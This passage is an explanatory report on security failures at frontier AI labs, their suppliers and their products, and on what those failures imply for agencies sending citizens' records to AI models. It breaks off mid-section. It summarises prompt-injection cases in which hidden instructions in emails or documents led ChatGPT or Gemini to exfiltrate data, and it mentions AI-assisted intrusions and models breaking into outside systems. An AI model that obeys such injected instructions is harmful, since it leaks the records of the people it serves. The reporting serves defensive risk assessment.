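# Security failures at frontier AI laboratories and what they imply for trusting them with sensitive government data

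## What does a government hand over when it uses a frontier AI model?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. All four sell to governments. Officials use the models to summarise documents, draft letters, write software and, increasingly, process the papers that citizens send in. Tax, health and benefits records therefore end up on computers that the government does not run. Labs have also disclosed leaks, breaches at their suppliers and, in 2026, intrusions by their own models into other organisations' systems. Anyone who signs these contracts now has to judge how far a government can trust the labs with records about its citizens.

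The prompt is everything an official sends to a model in one request, including any attached record. Inference means running the trained model to answer the request. The company that runs the model, called the inference provider, may be different from the lab that trained it, and it matters a good deal which of the two receives the record.

### The ways to buy

The simplest way for government data to reach a lab is through a consumer chatbot. When an official pastes text into a personal account, the agency has no contract with the lab and no record of what was shared. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may train on a consumer's chats if the user allows it, and it then keeps those chats longer.

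With an enterprise contract, the lab still runs the model, but it promises not to train on the customer's data by default and gives the agency's administrators control over accounts and storage. An agency can also rent a lab's model from a cloud company (Amazon's service is called Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry, Google's Vertex AI), which then acts as the inference provider. Some clouds have a separate section for government work, such as Amazon's GovCloud. An agency can also run a model on its own machines if it has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Labs rarely release the weights of their strongest models, so the agency usually has to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. OpenAI made an exception in 2025 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, where its models were installed on a government supercomputer.

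The product names don't make these distinctions clear. OpenAI runs ChatGPT FedRAMP itself, whereas ChatGPT Gov is only a front end that an agency installs in its own Microsoft Azure account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. Claude for Government runs inside an environment belonging to Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. An agency that buys it therefore adds a third company to the chain.

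FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, at Low, Moderate or High. High requires more than 400 security controls and an outside assessment, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. Claude for Government has a High grade and ChatGPT FedRAMP has Moderate, though OpenAI lists its models in GovCloud at High. The Pentagon has its own scale, on which Impact Level 5 covers sensitive material short of secret. Anthropic points out that these programmes authorise cloud services, and that a model is a software component inside one. A grade is therefore evidence about the hosting but not about how the model behaves.

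### The US federal deals

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US agencies, announced a deal for ChatGPT Enterprise at one dollar per agency (GSA, 2025). Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* cites a GSA spokesperson who said the list price had been $191 per user a year. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 at that price, instead of $1. Days later GSA announced that all three branches of government could get Claude for the same nominal price (GSA, 2025). Google asked 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI asked 42 cents for Grok.

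The period of nearly free access is now ending. OpenAI's new agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, has no licence fee and charges half price for usage. It includes GSA's own AI terms to protect government data, and state, local and tribal governments can use it too. More than a million government employees already had access and about 23 million are now eligible, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic followed on October 27 with 40% off usage, and about 500 government organisations use Claude, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. But Google has kept its 47-cent price and extended it to February 28, 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

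The Pentagon runs its own shared platform, GenAI.mil, for 3 million civilian and military staff, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reported that it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government in September 2026, both accredited at Impact Level 5. In March the department had designated Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply chain risk. One court ruled a designation unlawful in August, but another upheld a separate one in September. Anthropic describes the remaining restriction as covering direct use of Claude in defence contracts. Civilian agencies still buy Claude.

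It is harder to say how much of this is real use. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found just over 400 uses of AI with a named vendor in the 2025 federal inventories. OpenAI's technology, including Microsoft's Copilot, accounted for 234 of them, Alphabet's for 33, Anthropic's for 26 and xAI's for three. These proportions are rough at best, because the inventories mostly leave out national security and a use can mean one office or a whole department.

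Critics objected to the dollar deals from the start. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that a single compromise of OpenAI or Anthropic could expose sensitive government data, and that even without a leak, a company could keep the data, reuse it for other purposes or be forced to hand it over. In IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution complained that nobody had made clear how these systems would handle citizens' information. Much of the answer is in the companies' published terms, but it is scattered over many pages and changes over time.

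### The path of one case file

Dana Reyes, a hypothetical applicant, has applied to a state office for disability benefits. Her file, typical of such applications, holds her name and address, pay stubs showing $1,450 a month, and a doctor's letter with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. A caseworker attaches the file to a prompt and asks the model to check her income against the limit and summarise the medical evidence. Products for this kind of work are available. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) describes a platform that can process pay stubs, wage statements and leases from the public, with the state of Missouri among the first to try it.

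The request is encrypted when it leaves the caseworker's computer. If the agency has a gateway, a server between its staff and the outside service, the request goes there first. The gateway checks who is asking and may strip out names. It may also keep a log, which the agency's administrators can read and the agency can retain for as long as it chooses. If the request is sent to one of OpenAI's US or European addresses, Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for OpenAI, decrypts it within that region. Cloudflare's machines are then the first outside the agency to hold the diagnosis in readable form, though their job is to pass it on.

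The cloud host is the next party to handle the text. OpenAI does not own all the computers it uses, and it names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. In ordinary inference, the text sits unencrypted in memory while the model works on it, so whoever controls the machine could in principle copy it unless special hardware shields the memory from them.

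If the office had bought through Amazon, the lab would normally have seen neither its prompts nor its logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, copies each lab's software into accounts that the lab cannot enter. Microsoft likewise promises that prompts sent to OpenAI's models in Foundry are not available to OpenAI. But the same seller can handle data differently in another product. Berry (2026) points out in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that, since June 2026, OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle some requests to Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI is a subprocessor in that arrangement, meaning a supplier that handles a customer's data on behalf of the company the customer contracted with.

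Governments outside the United States also have to check where the model runs. OpenAI will store data in Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and several other countries, but it does not offer to run the model in them. A British claimant's file could be stored in Britain and still be sent abroad each time somebody asks the model a question about it.

The model itself keeps nothing, because answering a question does not alter its weights. Microsoft calls its hosted models stateless for this reason. Any data that remains is in the storage around the model. OpenAI may hold a half-processed, encrypted form of the prompt on the machine for up to 24 hours, to speed up follow-up questions. Some features, such as saved conversations, require longer storage. Providers also keep logs to catch customers who misuse the model. The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How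 long do you store my organization's data?*, the retention guide that Anthropic gives to enterprise customers, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Copy of the file | Who holds it | How long it may stay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log, OpenAI's API (its interface for software) | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety | OpenAI |
| Exchange saved by OpenAI's Responses feature | OpenAI | At least 30 days by default | OpenAI |
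| Uploaded file or saved conversation | OpenAI | Until someone deletes it | OpenAI |
| Prompt and answer, Claude API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| Chat in Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a period | Anthropic |
| Claude chat that safety software flags | Anthropic | Up to 2 years; the safety score up to 7 | Anthropic |
| Prompt to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Bedrock | Amazon | Up to 30 days | AWS |

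Small choices in how the caseworker uses the model affect how long the lab keeps the data. If the caseworker's software uploads Dana's file to OpenAI's file store, the copy stays until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. If the caseworker clicks thumbs-down on a poor summary, Anthropic keeps the data that goes with that feedback for five years. A government edition does not necessarily shorten these periods. OpenAI applies the same retention rules to ChatGPT FedRAMP as to ChatGPT Enterprise.

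People seldom read these logs, and the companies restrict who can. For its strongest models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits human review to a small group of approved staff, mainly for content that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve single requests after a manager approves. OpenAI may share samples of API customers' flagged content with outside moderators, and it lists two contractors for that work, TaskUs in the Philippines and Accenture in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Dana's file probably wouldn't get that far, but a safety classifier might flag a doctor's letter that mentions an overdose, so the most sensitive files may be the most likely to reach a human reader.

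The agency has limited say over OpenAI's suppliers. Under OpenAI's standard contract, the customer gives general authorisation for the listed subprocessors, and OpenAI notifies it of changes. The customer may audit at most once a year, and OpenAI can provide a summary of audit reports instead where the law permits.

A cautious agency will ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request, but the promise has limits. OpenAI grants it only to customers it approves, and features such as file storage keep data regardless. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular models, with written notice. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform, with an exemption for some customers. It had a serious reason, since some attacks become visible only across hundreds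 of requests and can't be detected once the records are deleted. But the policy has also created a new store of customers' prompts, and it is hard to reconcile with the terms that Anthropic gave public bodies in July, under which its agreement for health data required zero retention.

The holder of that stored data has already changed once. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon share their prompts with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Under the current terms, AWS keeps the data itself and shares none of it with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a plan to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. An agency that did its privacy review in June would have approved an arrangement that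 no longer exists. In every version, the agency has to rely on the provider's account of what is stored.

### What could go wrong with it

Security engineers ask whether a record keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Dana's file loses confidentiality if someone unauthorized reads it, such as an employer who learns her diagnosis or a blackmailer who threatens to publish it. It loses integrity if someone alters the file or the answer drawn from it. Changing $1,450 to $4,150 would make her ineligible, even though nothing had leaked and no alarm had gone off. It loses availability if the caseworker cannot reach the file or the service on the day a decision is due, and Dana's rent goes unpaid. Retention limits help only with confidentiality, so an agency that negotiates hard over them may still have done nothing to protect integrity or availability.

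The damage also depends on which copy an attacker reaches. A prompt in transit exposes one file for seconds. A log holds many files. If an office sends 400 files each working day to a provider that keeps logs for 30 days, the logs contain more than 8,000 files at any time, and if the provider keeps logs indefinitely by default, the number keeps growing. A connected database is worse still, because the model can fetch records that nobody put in a prompt. Microsoft leaves such data where the customer keeps it and retrieves only what seems relevant to each question, which avoids a second full copy. But anyone who takes over the connection, or tricks the model into misusing it, can reach whatever the connection has permission to read, which may be the records of every claimant in the state.

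A model trained on government data can memorise passages and repeat them to other users, and there is no reliable way to delete one person's data from a trained model. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. But some agencies will want to adapt a model by training it on their own case files, and they should treat the adapted model as a record of those files.

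Attackers want different things from this data. Criminals want data they can sell or use for extortion, so a large log is more useful to them than a single prompt. Insiders at the agency, the lab, the cloud host or a moderation contractor already have access, and encryption does little to stop someone whose job gives them the key. Approval rules and access logs exist mainly to guard against insiders. A foreign intelligence service can spend years on one target and may never reveal that it succeeded. It might be interested in Dana only because her sister works at a defence ministry.

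News reports tend to group every incident at a lab under "security", but different incidents pose different risks to Dana's file. If someone steals a model, they take its weights, which don't contain her file unless the lab or the agency trained the model on it. The theft is still bad news about the lab's defences, because the thief got deep into its network. If customer data leaks from the lab or one of its suppliers, the file itself may be out, and the agency needs to know at once which copy leaked and how long it has been exposed. A model can also break into the systems of an outside organisation that may never have dealt with the lab. Such a break-in need not leak any customer's prompts, but if the organisation is the state benefits office, Dana's file is at risk even if her caseworker has never used AI.

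## What security failures have the labs had in their own systems?

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and copied details of how the company designs its AI. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reported that executives told all staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. According to GZERO Media, employees had complained that the company was too lax, and that if a private individual could get in, so could China.

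OpenAI may well have been right that its customers had lost nothing, but only OpenAI was in a position to judge that, and customers did not learn of the incident for about fifteen months. The notification delay, the time between an incident and the affected party hearing of it, depends a good deal on whom the company considers affected.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on March 20, 2023, after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. It later found that the bug might also have shown billing details of 1.2% of its paying subscribers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* reported that, around the same time, the company fixed flaws that could have let an attacker take over an account and read its chat history. The forum intrusion became better known, but the bug that exposed users' data is more worrying for a benefits applicant like Dana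 Reyes.

### Anthropic's accidental leaks

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026, both of material it had made public itself. The first came from the software that runs its website. Every file that staff uploaded there was public unless someone marked it private, and close to 3,000 files that had not been published on the site were left publicly accessible. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, that anyone with some technical knowledge could fetch them without logging in. According to Quartz, Nolan found the files herself and asked two security researchers to assess them.

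Most of the files were old logos, banners and the like. But they also included details of a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered a serious cybersecurity risk. Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune contacted it on March 26. It blamed human error in setting up an outside tool, and said the drafts did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. Neither the company nor Fortune said how long the files had been open.

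Five days later, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with the original source code still attached, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. According to VentureBeat, security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed within hours and Anthropic withdrew the package. An early version of the tool had leaked in much the same way in February 2025. Anthropic said the new leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and was a packaging mistake, not a security breach.

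*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the failure is almost as worrying, because the checks themselves missed half a million lines of code thirteen months after a similar leak.

The code shows how the tool instructs the model but doesn't contain customers' prompts. Paz worried that its details about Anthropic's internal services could help a capable attacker. The leak matters to an agency mainly because the agency's own files depend on the same sort of settings. If someone at a lab left a log of prompts open by default, outsiders could download Dana's diagnosis as easily as the plans for the retreat.

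### Stolen and misplaced keys

In May 2026 attackers stole some of the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that OpenAI's staff and programs use to prove who they are. The attackers first hijacked TanStack, a family of free components that web developers build into their own software, and on May 11 they published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to VentureBeat. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and copied credentials from the code repositories (shared stores of source code) that those employees could open.

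OpenAI disclosed the theft two days after the attack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took only a limited set of credentials, and the company found no evidence that they had used the credentials, altered its software or reached user data. The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app really comes from OpenAI. A criminal with a working certificate could pass off spyware as ChatGPT, and on a caseworker's computer that spyware could read every file she opened without touching OpenAI's servers. OpenAI replaced the certificates, worked with the makers of operating systems to block misuse of the old ones, and found no fake apps. Mac users had until June 12 to update their OpenAI apps.

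After an earlier attack through a component called Axios, OpenAI had begun to roll out settings that would have stopped the download, but the two computers didn't have them yet. This is an ordinary sort of failure, and two days is quick compared with 2023. Still, an agency should ask a lab which machines have a given protection, because the lab can truthfully say it has adopted one while the rollout is unfinished.

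Companies also publish credentials by mistake. Wiz, a cloud security firm, searched GitHub, the website where programmers share code, for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Its *Exposure Report* found verified secrets from 65% of them, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. Besides the companies' main pages, Wiz searched old versions of files, deleted copies, automatic logs, and public code that employees had posted under their own names. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories.

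The 65% figure needs careful interpretation. Wiz's list covers only private companies, so it includes Anthropic but not Google or Meta. Wiz named only a couple of the firms with leaks, and neither is a frontier lab. It didn't run the same search on banks or retailers, so the scan can't show that AI companies are more careless than companies in other industries. Wiz also sells security software and has an interest in the problem looking large.

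A leaked key leads to a data breach only if someone finds it while it still works, it opens something valuable, and they take what's there. A few of these keys would have been valuable. A token from one unnamed company opened about 1,000 private models, and other keys exposed the data behind many of them. Wiz didn't report that anyone had misused the keys. The responses were perhaps more discouraging than the leaks, since almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no answer.

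### Break-ins by outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws. In the second half of 2026, two small security firms, both using AI, got far into the two labs' systems.

On July 25 three researchers at Hacktron AI took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they exploited out-of-date image software on OpenAI's public developer forum together with a fault in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open many services. The accounts were connected to OpenAI's private code, so the researchers could reach that too. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had access, then stopped.

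The researchers took less than three days and spent under $3,000 on AI usage. After an older Claude model failed to write the attack code, they wrote it with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that has looser restrictions for approved security researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. OpenAI fixed the flaw within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. It thanked the researchers, but the payment covered only the login fault because the forum was outside the bounty programme, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026).

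Staff at Cathedral, a start-up only months old, tried for a few days to break into Anthropic's systems and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral could then see meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. It also reached contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners.

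Cathedral reported the flaws in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on October 26. Anthropic confirmed the break-in but said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, that it cut off access the same day, and that it saw no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

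Neither company is neutral. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising for it. But Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Infobae is also right that detecting an intruder is different from stopping one. Anthropic's monitoring may have worked as the company describes, but Cathedral still reached the salaries and transcripts.

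Even contact details could help a foreign intelligence service identify the officials who manage an agency's account and target them with a convincing fake login page.

OpenAI has also had trouble with insiders. On October 1, 2026, it confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive company information. They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The researchers published a letter accusing the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had dismissed them over a "breach of trust" and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI's statements don't mention customer data, and outsiders can't judge who is right.

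### Flaws in the products themselves

An attacker may have more success getting an agency's data through a lab's product than through the lab's offices. Tyler Jespersen of Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, that made this possible. Codex used a piece of text from the customer's project in a command without checking it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes how an attacker who controlled that text could steal the token Codex uses to access the customer's code on GitHub.

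OpenAI gave the flaw its most serious rating and had fixed it by February 2026, but the public did not learn of it until March 30. The fixes included stricter input checks and tighter token controls, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools': Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex*. Programmers sometimes leave database passwords in source code, so an attacker who reads a benefits office's code could reach its case files even though they are stored elsewhere.

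ChatGPT has had flaws that put the content itself at risk. Some of them relied on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In 2025 the security firm Radware used a doctored email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a linked Gmail inbox for personal information and send it to an outside address. The inbox's owner didn't have to click on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 3, according to MyBroadband's *ChatGPT security flaw could have let hackers steal Gmail data*. Another firm, Check Point, found that prompt injection combined with a covert outgoing channel that ChatGPT's safeguards missed could have drawn data out of a conversation without the user noticing. OpenAI fixed that flaw on February 20, 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from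 ChatGPT conversations*.

Benefits offices are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because strangers send them documents all day. A hostile applicant could hide instructions in a pay stub. If the model that reads it can also open other people's records and send messages, it might send Dana's file outside the office even if no one there made a mistake.

The account takeover that the security firm Parameter found in October 2026 exposed more than either of these. An attacker only had to get someone to open a link to a shared chat to read that person's other chats, including ones they had never shared, and act from their account. An outside component for typing mathematical formulas did not properly check where incoming content came from, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI reproduced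 it, raised its severity three days later, blocked the attack by October 26 and paid $5,000. Parameter published its account on October 28. The developer Simon Willison thought the reward might be low given what the flaw could expose, and he has a point, since one well-placed official's chats could be worth far more to a spy.

Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it on real people. Radware had said much the same about the Gmail flaw. This is weak evidence because outside firms can't search OpenAI's logs. Only OpenAI could establish whether someone had already exploited either flaw.

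In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes an ordinary ChatGPT session in which the model gave him what looked like another person's medical information. OpenAI's bounty programme first closed his report as impossible to reproduce. It later reopened the case, told him that a wider review had validated an underlying fault that occurred "only in narrow conditions", and paid him $2,000 after OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI never confirmed that the text belonged to another user or contained health information. Uzonyi acknowledges this later in the document, although he claims in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data as real.

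So the leak may never have happened. Language models can invent a convincing medical record, and a user who receives one cannot tell whether it is genuine. The provider can compare it with what other customers had uploaded, and Uzonyi sensibly proposes that someone with access to the logs do so before closing such a report. This is a problem for cautious agencies, because a provider that has honoured a promise of zero data retention may have nothing left to compare.

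### The other labs

Most of these cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but other labs have had failures too. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, left a database open on the internet until Wiz found it in January 2025. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. That same month, Meta fixed a flaw that let users of its chatbot read other people's prompts and answers. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, because Grok's share button turned them into public web pages. Google fixed Gemini Enterprise, its product for organisations, after Noma Security showed that hidden instructions in a shared document could extract a company's emails and files.

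The longer lists for OpenAI and Anthropic may partly reflect press attention and bounty programmes that reveal flaws. A lab with few reported incidents might have better security or just fewer people looking for flaws. A government therefore can't rank the labs' security by counting their reported incidents.

### What each incident exposed

Customer content reached strangers through the 2023 ChatGPT bug, Grok's shared pages and DeepSeek's open database. The table's other customer-content entries are flaws that researchers demonstrated, except for Uzonyi's case, which remains unconfirmed. At OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, outsiders obtained internal documents, source code, credentials and some customers' account details, but nobody has shown that they obtained a real customer's prompts. The table leaves out breaches at suppliers such as Mixpanel and Mercor, as well as unauthorized access to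 Mythos. None of the incidents it lists involved a confirmed theft of model weights.

| Type of data | Incident | Who found it | Made public | Who is known to have obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Chat titles in ChatGPT | Users | March 2023 | Other users |
| Customer content | DeepSeek's open database | Wiz | January 2025 | Wiz; others unknown |
| Customer content | Prompts in Meta's chatbot | An outside researcher | July 2025 | The researcher |
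| Customer content | Grok's shared chats | Forbes | August 2025 | Anyone using a search engine |
| Customer content | Gmail linked to ChatGPT | Radware | September 2025 | Nobody beyond Radware's test |
| Customer content | Files linked to Gemini Enterprise | Noma Security | December 2025 | Nobody beyond Noma's test |
| Customer content | Covert channel out of ChatGPT | Check Point | 2026 | Nobody beyond Check Point's test |
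| Customer content | Apparent medical information in ChatGPT | Uzonyi | 2026 | Uzonyi, if it was real |
| Customer content | ChatGPT account takeover | Parameter | October 2026 | Nobody beyond Parameter's test |
| Account details | Anthropic's sales, staff and IT systems | Cathedral | October 2026 | Cathedral |
| Code | Claude Code | Chaofan Shou | March 2026 | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Code | OpenAI's private repositories | Hacktron AI | September 2026 | Hacktron had access but says it did not study the code |
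| Credentials | Secrets on GitHub from Forbes AI 50 companies | Wiz | November 2025 | Wiz; others unknown |
| Credentials | GitHub tokens in Codex | Phantom Labs | March 2026 | Nobody beyond Phantom Labs' test |
| Credentials | Two OpenAI employees' devices | OpenAI | May 2026 | The attackers |
| Internal documents | OpenAI's staff forum | Not public | July 2024 | The hacker |
| Internal documents | Anthropic's website files | Fortune | March 2026 | Fortune and its reviewers; others unknown |

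## What happens to data at the labs' suppliers and resellers?

A lab shares some of its data with suppliers, and many customers use a model through a reseller. An agency's data can therefore leak even if the lab's own systems are secure. Since late 2025 attackers have broken into several of these outside companies. In 2026 a large experiment also found outsiders reading prompts at companies that hadn't noticed anything wrong.

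### Mixpanel

OpenAI used an analytics company called Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had got into its systems and exported customer data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating but did not share the affected data until November 25, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

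The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but no chats, prompts, passwords or payment details. Dana's file would have been safe, but the details of the official who manages her agency's OpenAI account might have been in the data. OpenAI warned customers to watch for convincing fake emails.

OpenAI announced the breach the day after it received the data, but in the sixteen days before it received the data, it probably could not have told an agency whose details the attacker had. How long an agency waits to be notified depends partly on how long the lab's suppliers take to inform the lab. The agency has no contract with those suppliers, so it depends on whatever terms the lab has imposed on them.

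OpenAI's first notice described the people affected as API users. In December, OpenAI had to clarify that they also included some ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site, though it said it had notified all of them in the original round. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

### LiteLLM, Mercor and Mythos

LiteLLM is a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to many models. In early 2026 attackers tampered with a component used to build it and published a version that stole cloud credentials and other keys, according to Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link*.

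An attack on LiteLLM by a group called TeamPCP let another group, Lapsus$, break into Mercor, which recruits people to give AI companies feedback on their models. Lapsus$ allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data, including recruits' personal information, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Mercor also handles data from AI companies, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

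The Mercor data then helped a small group of people reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had leaked a draft announcement of the model in March, and had restricted access to selected organisations because of the cybersecurity risk. According to Tom's Hardware, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a worker at an Anthropic contractor used existing access to the company's services to get in. The group used the Mercor data to learn how earlier models were named, and guessed the model's online address from those patterns. The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

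The links between these breaches are looser than Tom's Hardware suggests. It presents them as one chain, in which the LiteLLM breach led to Mercor's and Mercor's led to Anthropic's. It starts the chain with fake security credentials that LiteLLM allegedly got from a company called Delve. A false certificate can hide a weakness but doesn't let anyone in, and a guessed address should be useless to someone without permission to open it. The contractor's access probably mattered more than anything in Mercor's files. Still, naming patterns were useful to an intruder here, though a company that leaked them would normally call them harmless.

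Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights or saw any customer's prompts. It used Mythos where Anthropic was running it, so an agency's records were not at stake. The incident should still worry agencies because a contractor's access was enough to reach a model that Anthropic was trying hard to restrict, and the contractors who review customers' flagged chats need access to those chats.

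Labs also give special access to outside testers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had an API key stolen in March 2026 after a bug switched off the login check on a researcher's server. The thieves used about $600,000 of free credits from an unnamed model developer over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR didn't notice at first because its usage was always high and the key had no spending limit. In May, other attackers probed its public systems for a way to reach frontier models. METR found no evidence that they obtained anything confidential.

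### Fireworks and Notion

Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, isn't a frontier lab but handles the same kind of data. On October 6, 2026, it discovered a breach in which a criminal group stole account details, billing information and secrets such as access keys. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they got into Fireworks' development machines through that company and reached datasets and more customer information, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

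Notion, which makes an app for team notes and documents, was a Fireworks customer. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside the app and for a feature called Insights that showed customers how they were using AI.

Fireworks notified Notion of the incident on November 2, and Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November 12 Notion was warning that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

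Deleting the data in November could not affect copies stolen in October. Notion learned that customer data might be involved 13 days after the theft if the attackers took the transcripts in the second intrusion, or a month after if they took them in the first. A benefits office that kept case notes in Notion would have found out even later, and probably would not have known of the company involved.

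Most of the transcripts had no account name attached, but they may still contain details such as someone's name, address and diagnosis. Without an account name, it is also harder for the company to work out whom to warn.

The thieves may have wanted access to AI models rather than the chats. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of what Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and often resell it. Greig reported that some victims incurred $1 million in fraudulent charges before they cut the thieves off. An agency's records could therefore end up with criminals who broke in to steal computing time.

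### The Dragos experiment

Customers usually learn of a breach only when a victim or a thief reveals it. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos and creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, tried to find breaches from the outside. His team sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November, and *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports what happened to them.

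Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Some were unique web links, and others were working AWS keys to empty accounts. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If somebody tried a key, Dragos could trace it to the original prompt and look up that prompt's intended model and privacy setting.

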